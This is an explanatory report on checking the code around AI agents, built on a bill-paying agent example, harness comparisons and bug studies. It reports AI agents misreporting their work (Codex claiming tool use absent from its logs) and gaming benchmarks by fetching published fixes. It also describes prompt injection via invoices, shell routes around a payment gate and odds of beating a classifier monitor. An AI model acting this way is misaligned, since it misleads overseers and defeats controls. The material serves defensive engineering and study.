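# Software Assurance for the Code Around an AI Agent: Review, Testing, Verification and Their Limits

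## Agent orchestration code and the methods for checking it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model picks the actions and ordinary program code carries them out. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text, and it cannot open a file or move money on its own. Software assurance is the much older practice of gathering evidence that a program does what people require of it. Its main methods are code review, static analysis, testing and formal verification, all developed for programs in which a person had written every step in advance. In an agent, only the code around the model is fixed, and the model generates the sequence of actions anew on each run.

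Research on agents as software is recent, but *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) already reviews 355 papers on how developers specify, build, test and maintain agents. Testing had the largest share of the contributions, and requirements, or working out what the agent should do, had the smallest. According to the survey, agents are awkward to engineer because execution paths vary between runs, a failure can span the model's decisions and the tools, and a change to a prompt or a model can alter behaviour that developers had already accepted.

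### Model, harness and tool call

The usual shorthand is agent = model + harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model: the loop, the tools, the prompts, the handling of context, the permissions and the configuration. Orchestration code is the part of the harness written in a programming language. The rest is natural language, such as the system prompt (standing instructions that the harness sends with each request) and the tool descriptions.

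Code and prose constrain an agent differently. A sentence in the prompt that forbids large payments is a request, and the model may or may not follow it. An `if` statement that refuses large payments works whatever the model produces. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, builds this difference into the definition: a system counts as an agent harness only if it has a loop, a tool interface, management of the model's context, and at least one control that works without the model's cooperation. A cap on the number of tool calls qualifies. A line in a log does not, because it leaves the course of the run unchanged. The broader usage, which Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* records from product documentation, takes in any wrapper around a model, with or without such a control. (The "evaluation harness" of a benchmark is something else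 again. It runs a finished agent on a set of tasks and marks the results.)

A tool call is a structured request from the model that the harness executes as a function. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a tool name and arguments, and the developer's application extracts them, runs the operation and sends back the result. The model receives only the tool's schema (its name, description and expected arguments) and later the result, not the tool's code.

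A small example shows the parts at work. Suppose a firm uses an agent to pay its bills. The agent has two tools: `read_invoice`, which returns the text of an invoice, and `pay_supplier(account, amount)`, which transfers money. The firm also keeps a supplier register, a list of the bank accounts it has agreed to pay. The orchestration code could be as short as this:

```
messages = [SYSTEM_PROMPT, task]
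while True:
    reply = model(messages, TOOL_SCHEMAS)
    messages.append(reply)
    if not reply.tool_calls:
        return reply.text
    for call in reply.tool_calls:
        if gate(call):
            result = TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)
        else:
            result = "refused"
        messages.append(result)
```

On each pass the harness sends the model the whole conversation so far, since the model keeps no memory between calls. A reply without tool calls ends the run. Otherwise the harness sends each call to `gate`, the permission gate, which is code that allows the call, refuses it or escalates it to a person before anything runs. For an allowed call, the harness looks up the function by name, runs it with the model's arguments and appends the result to the conversation. Programmers often call a pass a "turn", but Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code, its coding agent,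 uses the word for a complete response with any number of tool calls.

The twelve lines do not determine the order of the tool calls. If told to pay the July invoices, the model might request `read_invoice` on the first pass and `pay_supplier` on the second, then report that the job is done. On another run, it might read every invoice before paying any, or read one of them twice.

Production harnesses range from a few thousand lines to more than a million, but Barbaste and colleagues find that each must take a position on the same seven subsystems, even if the position is to leave one out:

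- The agent loop alternates calls to the model with the execution of actions, and holds the conditions for stopping and for recovering from failures.
- Model integration assembles the prompt and translates it into the format of whichever company serves the model.
- Tools and actions are the operations open to the model, together with the code that performs them.
- Memory and context management selects the text that goes into the model's limited input on each pass and stores what later sessions will need.
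- Safety and permissions code determines what runs, what waits for a person's approval and what is forbidden, and it isolates the programs that do run.
- Orchestration, in the narrow sense of that study, starts sub-agents and coordinates them (so "orchestration code", which covers all of the programmed harness, is the wider term).
- Extensibility lets users add capabilities through configuration, plug-ins, or skills, which are stored packages of instructions or code that an agent loads when a task calls for them.

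The accounts agent has a loop, a tool table and a gate, but almost none of the other components. Its message list grows until it no longer fits the model's input.

### Two properties of the accounts agent

The firm would like two things to be true of its agent. Call them P and Q.

P: no payment goes to an account outside the supplier register.

Q: the agent pays the invoices the user meant.

A programmer can state P over tool calls. If R is the register, then for every call *c* that the harness executes, *c*.name = `pay_supplier` implies *c*.account ∈ R. Deciding this for one call takes an argument and a list, and the gate that enforces it is four lines long:

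```
def gate(call):
    if call.name == "pay_supplier":
        return call.arguments["account"] in REGISTER
    return call.name == "read_invoice"
```

Checking the account is this easy only because `pay_supplier` takes it as a named argument. If an agent paid bills by operating the bank's website, the gate would receive screen positions and keystrokes, with no account number to look up. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fuzzy security boundary, because rules about clicks are brittle and rules at a much higher level may not be enforceable. The paper cites ceLLMate, a sandboxing framework for browser agents that avoids this problem by checking the web requests the clicks produce.

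Q can't be checked the same way, because no function of a tool call computes what the user had in mind. "The July invoices" may be those dated in July, those received in July or those due in July, and the user may have forgotten that one of them is in dispute. The firm can write approximations, such as requiring that each amount match an invoice and that no invoice be paid twice. But each of these is another rule like P, and a run could satisfy them all and still pay a bill the user wanted held back. Neither property implies the other. Paying the right supplier ten times satisfies P but violates Q, while paying a new supplier who isn't yet in the register violates P but may be exactly what the user meant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the gap as an open research problem, because enforcing a policy, a machine-readable set of rules, does not establish that the policy captures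 the constraints its users intended.

### What P depends on

The text of an invoice comes from outside the firm, and the harness appends it to the same list of messages as the user's request. Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. An invoice might contain wording that redirects the payment, and if the model follows it, the next tool call will carry the attacker's account number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that a language model processes trusted and untrusted text as one stream of tokens, and that persistent attackers have kept getting past the delimiters developers put around the untrusted part.

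Forbidding the model to act on anything it reads would severely limit the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a tool's documentation is itself outside text, and the model can learn to use the tool only if that text changes its behaviour. They distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, but current agents are poor at determining either. For the accounts agent, P stops an injected instruction that names an unregistered account, but not one that inflates the amount owed to a registered supplier.

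Even that protection holds only if every payment passes through the gate. The requirement that every action with an effect do so is called complete mediation. Suppose the firm later adds a third tool, `run_shell`, which runs any command on the machine, perhaps to convert scanned documents. Once the gate allows a command, that command could in principle contact the bank without calling `pay_supplier`. P would remain true as a formula about `pay_supplier` calls even if money went to an unregistered account. To make P true of all payments again, the firm would have to confine the shell in a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach, and block the route to the bank.

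Mediation can also fail because of where a tool runs. Anthropic executes calls to a few tools, such as web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and execution usually finishes before the application receives the response. In those cases, a gate in the developer's loop comes too late to block the call. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a gate to span several enforcement points, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, provided that together they cover every security-relevant action before it happens and nothing can bypass them.

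The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. For P it contains the gate, the loop that calls the gate, the register and anything able to edit it, `pay_supplier` (which must pay the account it receives), the Python interpreter and the operating system. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, gives a full list that includes the runtime's own managers, the interpreter, the storage, the host operating system and the human operator when approving an action. It excludes the model's output, skills and the contents of repositories. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a shorter list (a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters and an append-only log) and requires that none of the five depend on a language model. This list omits the interpreter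 and the operating system, though by definition they belong to the base of anything that runs on them.

Some products use a model to help decide which of an agent's actions to allow. Anthropic describes Claude Code's "auto mode" as using a separate classifier model to review actions in the user's place, and Barbaste and colleagues found a comparable reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Both products also apply fixed rules. But wherever the model's verdict is the only check on a request, the model is part of the trusted base, and the protection is only probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time. An attacker who made a hundred independent attempts against it would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

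### Review, static analysis, testing and verification

In code review, a person who has some idea of what the code is for reads the source text, usually a proposed change, and lists suspected defects. Review is useful because the reader can compare the program with intentions nobody wrote down. For example, a reviewer of the accounts agent might notice that any clerk can add an account to the register, or wonder why the gate ignores the amount. Review depends on the reader understanding the language and the libraries and paying attention, and a review that finds no defects doesn't prove that the code has none.

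Static analysis uses a program to examine source code without running it. The analyser checks the code against a set of rules, such as "no data from an outside source reaches this function unchecked", and lists the places where the code may break them. Because it considers paths through the code instead of single runs, it can cover executions that no tester thought of. No algorithm can decide every interesting question about every program, so an analyser misses some violations, raises some false alarms, or does both. Its results also depend on its rules describing the libraries correctly. The accounts agent's code contains the expression `TOOLS[call.name]`, where the function name comes from the model at run time, so the safe course is for the analyser to assume that any tool may run there with any arguments.

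Testing runs the program on chosen inputs and compares its behaviour with a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether that behaviour is correct. It exercises the real code on a real machine with its real libraries, so a failed test is strong evidence of a fault. A pass covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Testing also assumes that the oracle is right and that the test environment resembles the one in use. The gate is easy to test with an account on the register, an account off it, a malformed account and an empty register. The whole agent is harder to test because the same request can lead to different runs, so twenty successes out of twenty are only a sample from a distribution. Q is also hard to test because the oracle would have to be the user.

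Formal verification establishes, by proof or exhaustive search, that every possible run of the code, or of a mathematical model of it, meets a precise specification. P suits this method well. Before the first pass the agent has paid nobody, so P holds. If P holds before a given pass, it also holds afterward, because the only line that can execute a payment runs after `gate` has returned true, and `gate` returns true for a payment only when the account is on the register. P is therefore an invariant, meaning that it holds at every step of every run. The argument assumes that the register does not change between the check and the transfer, that the mathematical description of the code matches what the machine executes, that the rest of the trusted base works correctly, and that P is what the firm wanted.

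That proof uses no facts about the model. It covers every reply the model could return, so it holds whether the model is good, poor or under an attacker's influence, but it cannot identify the replies that pay the right bills. Checkers have more to work with in most programs. In a fixed pipeline that always retrieves, then generates, then formats, a reviewer can follow the order of events in the source. De Macedo excludes such pipelines from the concept of a harness. By contrast, Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent as leaving no fixed program to analyse, since it in effect synthesises many programs as it runs. If the model chooses the control flow at run time, what does checking the code establish about the agent?

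## How much of an agent's behaviour its code determines

Checking an agent's code establishes a good deal about its behaviour if the code holds the agent's plans, goals and memory, but much less if the code only passes text to a model and runs the output. Several writers on AI safety have argued that agents keep their plans, goals and memory in readable form, or that engineers could build them that way. Others expect the readable parts to matter less as models improve.

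### The argument from readable scaffolds

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued for readable structure before language-model agents were in wide use. He proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a bounded task, including the task of building further systems, instead of one general agent that improves itself. Such an agent would hide the functions that develop new abilities inside a single opaque system. The services model puts them in separate components with known connections, so engineers can test each one alone, reuse those that have proved stable and send the whole design to independent reviewers. They can do this without reading a neural network's weights because they control each component from outside, through what information it receives, what it keeps between tasks and how much computing it gets. Drexler cautioned that some arrangements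 of stable components could still behave in unexpected ways, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a similar argument about language-model agents in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their language agent is a model plus files of plain sentences that function as beliefs, desires, plans and observations. The sentences have these functions because an ordinary program controls when the model reads and writes them. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a written backstory and a running log of observations. The program prompted the model to score the memories for importance, draw general conclusions from them and write a plan for the next day.

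On this account, anyone can find out the agent's goal by opening the file. The developer also states the goal in English, which avoids a familiar failure of trained agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recall a boat-racing program that learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets because its training had rewarded hitting targets and not finishing the race. An agent with the written goal of winning the race would have no reason to do that. They conclude that language agents should cut the estimated chance of a catastrophic loss of control by about a factor of ten. In one worked example, a 10% estimate by Carlsmith falls to 0.05%, and in a more cautious one it falls to 1.9%. These figures illustrate a judgement and are not measurements.

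They concede that how the model writes a plan remains uninterpretable, but reply that the same is true of human neurons, and people can still explain one another's actions by reasons. They also address the worry that a more advanced model might have its own aims and slip them into the plans. They answer that the model does not know its output drives an agent, and that anything it stored for later would be in the readable memory.

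The first part of that answer no longer fits how developers build agents. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions at each step (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the model has a detailed account of the agent it is driving. The model's weights can also hold some of that knowledge. They cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another harness.

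An agent's written plan does not necessarily govern its actions. Suppose the model in the accounts agent writes "I will pay the three July invoices." The harness appends the sentence to the message list, but the orchestration code never reads it, so the next tool call can depart from it. If the model instead had to submit a list of accounts and amounts, and a separate program paid exactly that list, the text a reviewer reads would determine the payments.

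In a later essay on "open agencies", Drexler asks for this stronger arrangement. Models propose several plans, other systems compare and criticise them, and separate agents with budgets and deadlines carry out the selected plan. The plan has to be intelligible to the components that execute it, so it cannot exist only as activity inside a network. In a footnote, Drexler describes agents based on language models as opaque and unitary, and doubts that they are the best starting point for safe AI. His argument therefore offers little reassurance about a single model in a loop, even if it keeps clear notes.

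Some readers thought even a separate plan was too weak. One commenter on the essay *The Open Agency Model* wanted researchers to examine the network's activations as it wrote the plan, for evidence that the plan was not deceptive. Another, replying to the version that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted on the Alignment Forum, asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture.

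### Whether better models absorb the scaffold

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that methods exploiting more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who want results sooner build in their own knowledge of the problem instead. Sutton was not writing about agents, but his conclusion extends naturally to them. Hand-written planners, memory schemes and specialised tools would help today's model and lose their value with the next one. Behaviour that a reviewer could once read in the code would then be determined by the model's weights.

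*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, says that the report neglected foundation models, which developers train once and then use for many tasks. Its author had come away from the report imagining a new model trained from scratch for each job in the economy. The open-agency essay addresses this by saying that the architecture describes roles, and that one large model could fill any or all of them. The roles are still separate, but the separation is less useful because a critic built on the same model as the planner may share its blind spots, and Drexler's scheme relies on diverse and independent evaluators.

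Experiments on single parts of a harness mostly fit the prediction. Liu and Han cite a context-management package that nearly doubled a small model's score when its input was limited to 20,000 tokens. They also cite a study by Fan and colleagues, who varied the context management, tools and planning inside one light harness and found that capable models did as well with only a command shell, at lower cost. Other evidence goes against the prediction. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Lin and colleagues automatically improved the harness of a shell-only agent and traced the gains to tools, middleware and long-term memory, with none from the system prompt alone. In *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) also propose automating harness design. They make the stronger claim that the harness, not the model, determines how an agent acts, but they report no experiments.

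### Eleven harnesses, from 100 lines to a million

Barbaste and colleagues show that developers differ widely on how much code an agent needs. At the small end of their eleven systems is mini-SWE-agent, a research baseline from Princeton and Stanford. Its core is about 100 lines, in a source tree of about 5,000, and consists of one loop, one prompt template, one tool (a shell), a growing list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. At the large end is OpenAI's Codex, with about 1.1 million lines of Rust. The line counts are approximate and do not compare well across languages, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain.

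Most of the extra code does things other than make decisions. Roughly three-fifths of the non-test source of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, is user interfaces and developer kits. Codex has six-figure line counts for network transports, plugins and a voice layer. None of the eleven runtimes imports a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, so a reviewer will find a hand-written loop in each. The study also compared eight of the systems with their source from a quarter earlier and found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration, where a program can check them.

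So the industry is not simply moving toward thin harnesses, which have little code and leave planning and recovery to the model. The study calls Pi, a deliberately minimal agent, part of a countertrend.

Barbaste and colleagues also observe that a more sophisticated loop does not predict a better benchmark score. They cite the developers' own figures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix so that the project's tests pass: 77.6% for OpenHands (which has an elaborate event-logging engine), more than 74% for mini-SWE-agent, 72.7% for Claude Code and 69.1% for Codex. The study dropped these figures from its comparison table because each came from a different model in a different configuration, so the effect of the harness can't be separated from that of the model.

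### Same model, different harness

Separating the code's effect from the model's takes an experiment that holds the model fixed. Some early ones found large effects. Liu and Han list one study in which the scores of six harnesses over the same pool of models spanned 23.8 percentage points, and another in which the scores of five harnesses on one model spanned 27.4 points. In the second study, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread came from how well the researchers had connected each harness to the benchmark. Nearly all these comparisons ran each combination only once, although ten runs of a single unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified had differed by up to 6 points.

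Liu and Han therefore used reruns as their baseline. They ran seven models through Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated the runs with nothing changed. After dropping eight SWE-bench Verified tasks that need a public web service, they split the rest into the 45 hardest and 447 others. On the hard tasks they counted how often a task's outcome differed between two runs. For the five models with reruns in all three harnesses, they also measured how much the sets of edited files overlapped, where 1 means identical.

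| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different outcome (median) | Overlap of edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the harness altered the results about as much as rerunning the same harness did. On the larger set, which four models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2). These harnesses send the most and the least fixed text per step, respectively. *Agents' Last Exam*, a separate benchmark that Liu and Han cite, also suggests that the harness has a relatively small effect. Scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses running one model, and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

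Averages hid real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. The deficit with Qwen probably came from how OpenCode handled its cap on reply length. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended that way, and all but one failed. Raising the cap increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, a gain that fell just short of statistical significance.

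The harness had a clearer effect on cost, though that too depended on the model. The most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses despite its short prompt. It took 141 steps, compared with Claude Code's 104, and resent its growing history at each one. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 successive versions of a single harness, over which token use nearly doubled without a significant gain in score.

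These are null results from a modest number of tasks. On 45 tasks the design would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and on 445 it reliably detects a difference of about 5 points. A harness could raise a given model's score by 3 points and the study would probably miss it.

### The status of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability, after finding that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited the 138 problems that models most often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), about a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The decision is covered in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.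 Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Absolute scores on the benchmark, including the four that developers reported for their own harnesses, therefore mean less than they seem to. Comparisons between harnesses are also affected, because a task tends to fail under every harness if its tests reject good fixes, and to pass under every harness if the model remembers the fix. Both kinds of task shrink the measured difference between harnesses, so part of the agreement that Liu and Han found could be an artefact of the benchmark.

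Their own figures suggest the problem is not small. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, failed at most 34 of the 492 tasks they used. Even if all eight of the tasks they dropped were among the 82 with faulty tests, 74 of those remained, and the model must have passed at least 40 of them. Its fixes may have happened to suit narrow tests, or it may have seen the accepted fixes in training, and the pass rate doesn't show which.

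Network access also contaminates comparisons between agents. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the agents' network access, but a model could still reproduce a fix it had memorised. Older comparisons that left the network open may have measured how readily each agent looked up the answer.

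The main finding also has some support beyond SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet tasks, where the data ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between harnesses, and on 150 data-analysis tasks, where Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next. Because they tested one model on these two benchmarks, the results are only suggestive for other kinds of work.

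### What a thin harness does to an audit

A pass rate measures how often an agent completes its task, not what the agent was prevented from doing. If two accounts agents paid the same bills equally well, a benchmark would score them alike, even if one ran behind the gate that enforces P and the other had no gate. Harnesses may therefore determine whether P is enforced, despite the finding that they hardly change pass rates.

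Less code makes an agent easier to audit. One person can read a 100-line loop in a sitting, but not 1.1 million lines, and every line that can affect a tool call belongs to the trusted computing base. Some faults are also easier to see in a short loop. In one run with Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent failed 11 of the 45 hard tasks because the conversation outgrew the model's input limit. Its source has no code for shortening the history, so a reader could have predicted this failure, though not how often it would occur.

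The disadvantage is that the model has to make decisions that larger harnesses make in code. Barbaste and colleagues describe several such decisions. OpenHands has a detector for five patterns of getting stuck, such as repeating the same action and receiving the same error. Claude Code runs two tool calls at once only if the tools' developers have marked them as safe to combine, and it treats unmarked tools as unsafe. A reviewer can read, question and test these rules. In mini-SWE-agent, the model has to notice that it is stuck, and if it doesn't, only the limit on steps or cost will stop it.

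The choice of tools involves a similar trade-off. Claude Code has 43 typed tools, which take named arguments of stated kinds, while mini-SWE-agent has only a shell. A single shell leaves less code to read, but it can do whatever the programs on the machine can do, and working out a command's effect from its text is hard enough to need separate treatment. Developers of coding agents may not have to accept that trade-off. Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code and ran Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hard tasks, and the score stayed within one task of the unmodified runs. Removing the file-editing tools instead made no more difference. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that Claude Code needed the shell, its hardest tool to audit, for these tasks.

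### Three ways to build the accounts agent

The firm from the previous section could build its agent as a fixed workflow, with typed tools, or around a shell. In a workflow the programmer writes the order of steps, and the model fills in values:

```
for invoice in invoices_dated(month):
    account, amount = model_extract(invoice.text)
    if account in REGISTER and invoice.id not in PAID:
        pay_supplier(account, amount)
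        PAID.add(invoice.id)
```

A reviewer can tell from these five lines that P holds and that a run makes at most one payment per invoice. A malicious invoice can corrupt only its own two values, and the account must still be on the register. The reviewer might also spot that a crash between the last two lines would leave a payment unrecorded, so the next run would pay the invoice again. The programmer has decided that "the July invoices" means invoices dated July, which helps the auditor but is bad for a user who meant something else. Such pipelines can also perform well. Barbaste and colleagues note that Agentless, a fixed sequence of locating, repairing and validating, proved competitive with agent loops on a smaller version of SWE-bench.

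With typed tools, as in the twelve-line loop, the code does not determine the order of events. Ten calls to two tools can come in 1,024 sequences, before counting the arguments. But the reviewer still has a complete list of possible effects, because the agent can only read an invoice or pay a registered account. P holds in all 1,024 sequences. The code no longer enforces the limit of one payment per invoice, and to restore it the firm would have to make the gate keep a record of payments. After a run, the log of tool calls shows each account and amount in plain form.

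In the shell version, ten calls can produce only one sequence of tool names, `run_shell` ten times. All the variation is in the arguments, and each argument is a program the model has just written. The loop is the shortest of the three, but a reviewer learns almost nothing about payments by reading it. To determine whether P holds, the reviewer has to find out which bank credentials the machine holds, which network addresses the sandbox allows, and whether anything outside the sandbox checks the account number. If the firm then takes the credentials off the machine and puts payments behind a separate service that accepts only an account and an amount, it has rebuilt `pay_supplier` with a gate in front of it.

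## Defects where the code meets the model

The proof that P holds, like any audit of a harness, relies on the orchestration code working as its author intended. Bug reports are the best public evidence of where it doesn't. Users of open-source projects report faults on GitHub as "issues", and developers propose fixes as "pull requests". Researchers have read several thousand such reports. Many describe ordinary programming mistakes, but some describe failures that occur only when the code mishandles a particular reply from the model.

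### Bugs in agent frameworks

A framework is a library that supplies ready-made parts of a harness. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (Zhang, Zhang and Tan, 2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents. The study included only reports with a linked fix to the framework's core code, and excluded cases where the code worked as intended but the model did the task badly.

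Crashes and error messages accounted for 54% of the bugs. Another 11% stopped the framework from starting, mostly because imports failed, and 10% produced the wrong output. The smaller categories include faults that may not raise an error, such as agents acting in the wrong order (5%), settings the framework ignored (3%) and incomplete logs (3%).

General programming mistakes caused 52% of the 409 bugs, and the most common was a case that the programmer had not handled. Another 22% were specific to agents, and more than half of those (48) were mismatches between the framework and a particular model. In 25 of the mismatches, the framework sent a request that the model or its interface couldn't handle properly. For example, AutoGen sent several system messages to a Gemini model that responded only to the last one, and the fix merged them. In another 19, the framework failed to parse or combine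 the model's replies. The remaining bugs came from incorrect documentation, conflicts with other software and user error.

The code that connects a framework to its models had the most bugs, 101 of the 409 (25%). It includes prompts, adapters for each company's interface and parsers for the replies. Only 47 of those 101 fixes (47%) came with a test, compared with 66% of fixes to the code that coordinates agents and 61% of fixes to tools. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers test the most bug-prone layer too little. But fixes to memory and data handling (45%) and to infrastructure (31%) had tests even less often. The rate for all fixes to code was 51%. *AgentBug-Smith* (Cheng, Rahardja and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for reproducing harness bugs, reports tests in the fixes for 47% of its issues, so a low rate may be typical of agent projects. Neither study gives a comparable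 rate for ordinary software.

Programs that developers build with these frameworks also fail mostly in visible ways. In *When Agents Fail*, Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code samples about agent bugs, leaving out the frameworks' own repositories. Crashes made up 61% of the bugs from Stack Overflow and 47% of those from GitHub. Silent failures, in which the agent failed at a task without logging the failure, made up 2% on Stack Overflow and 6% on GitHub.

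These samples favour bugs that are easy to see and repeat. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of resolved issues misses silent and unreported failures. Of the 273 bugs whose triggers they analysed, 251 involved a particular configuration and only 12 an unusual reply from the model. Configuration bugs are easier to repeat because a developer can restore a configuration exactly but cannot make a model produce the same reply on demand.

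### Bugs that need a particular reply

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for bugs that appear only when the model behaves in a certain way and the harness handles that behaviour badly. They call these bugs agent-reactive. They started with 32,373 issues from Codex, Gemini CLI (Google's command-line coding agent), LangChain and CrewAI, and filtered out feature requests, bugs that never reach a model call and reports with little discussion. Two of the researchers read the remaining 3,037 issues and classed 255, or 8.4%, as agent-reactive. This percentage is a share of the reports people discussed and doesn't measure how often users run into these bugs.

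In one CrewAI defect, the model called a tool for questioning another agent but didn't specify which agent to ask. The harness used an empty value instead, the tool's code tried to treat it as text, and the user saw a raw Python error. The harness could have rejected the incomplete call before the tool ran.

Of the 255 bugs, 108 were silent errors, in which the agent seems to finish normally but the result is wrong. Another 71 were crashes, 34 showed an error instead of a reply, 33 repeated an action without progress, and 9 left the agent hanging. In one silent error, Codex reported that it had started an application, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected a network request. It had no access to those tools, and the log contained no such calls.

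The table lists the model behaviours that triggered the bugs and how developers responded. In some cases developers changed the harness or blamed the model. In the rest, they gave no clear position or did not reply.

| Model behaviour | Reports | Silent errors | Developers changed the harness | Developers blamed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow task instructions | 67 | 54 | 11 | 22 |
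| Put unexpected values in a tool call | 62 | 9 | 22 | 5 |
| Broke the format the parser expected | 49 | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action that the harness could not manage | 23 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Made false claims about its work or surroundings | 20 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Returned an empty reply | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Overfilled the context | 11 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Used a tool or argument name that does not exist | 11 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

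Ignored instructions and false claims account for 72 of the 108 silent errors and 27 of the 39 cases in which developers blamed the model, but only 12 of the 62 changes to the harness. Code can reject a malformed tool call, but no general test oracle exists for false claims in fluent text, so users have to compare the text with the log themselves.

The harness also affects what the user sees after a given model behaviour. When a tool call contained an unexpected value, 11 of LangChain's 12 cases ended in a crash, because the framework often passes on the underlying Python error. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so it can retry, and 13 of its 29 cases ended in a loop.

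### A summary that left out finished edits

OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes context compaction in Codex. When the model's context window (the limit on its input) is nearly full, Codex prompts the model to summarise the conversation, then clears the window and starts again from the summary. In the code change that introduced the feature, *feat: context compaction*, the new conversation consists of the user's earlier messages and the summary. It leaves out the tool calls, so if the summary omits a finished edit, the model's input contains no record of it.

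Issue 5957 in the Codex repository went as follows:

1. A user set Codex to work on a Java project and expected it to keep editing until the task was complete.
2. The model edited several files, and the harness saved the changes to disk.
3. The conversation grew long, and the harness compacted it into a short summary that did not mention those edits.
4. With only that summary to go on, the model drew up a new plan, as if it had just started, and waited for the user.
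5. The harness treated this as a normal ending, because, as OpenAI describes the loop, it stops whenever the model replies with a message instead of a tool call.

To discover that the summary omits the edits, someone has to compare it with the files on disk or the log of tool calls. Reviewing the compaction code wouldn't reveal the fault, because no line discards the edits. The code requests a summary and uses whatever comes back, and the agent could have carried on if the summary had been complete. The model's output alone doesn't reveal the fault either. A short summary looks much the same whether or not it is complete, and a fresh plan is a sensible response to an input with no record of finished work.

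The accounts agent could fail in the same way at greater expense. Suppose compaction occurs after it has paid three of ten invoices, and the summary omits the payments. The model may start again from the first invoice and pay three suppliers twice. P does not rule this out, but a gate that kept a record of payments would. Similarly, a coding harness could add its own list of edited files to the summary, since it carried out the edits.

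Compaction is common enough for this to matter. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington analysis of recorded coding sessions, found at least one compaction in 17% of Codex sessions and 4% of Claude sessions. In Codex, 83% of compactions began mid-task rather than at a new user request. OpenAI confirmed in its own tests that performance declined as compactions accumulated in a session. It changed the harness to avoid summarizing summaries and added a warning advising users to keep conversations short. Complaints have continued. In *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user described Codex rereading the same files after each compaction, even with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one person's account, and the cause is unconfirmed.

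### A sub-agent that kept delegating

Codex can start sub-agents to work on parts of a task. In issue 13491, the main agent had the harness start one with a copy of the main agent's conversation. The harness added a message telling the sub-agent to treat the next user message as its own task. But the copied conversation was about dividing up work among sub-agents, and the sub-agent's model continued in that role. It did not follow the added message and tried to start sub-agents of its own.

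The code that copies the conversation worked as designed, and the added message was correct. Allowing a sub-agent to delegate is also reasonable in itself, so to find the defect a reviewer would have to predict that the model would give more weight to the long history than to the short message at the end. The log of the model's output would contain a well-formed request to start a sub-agent, much like the one the main agent was right to make. The request is a mistake only because it came from a sub-agent that had inherited the main agent's conversation.

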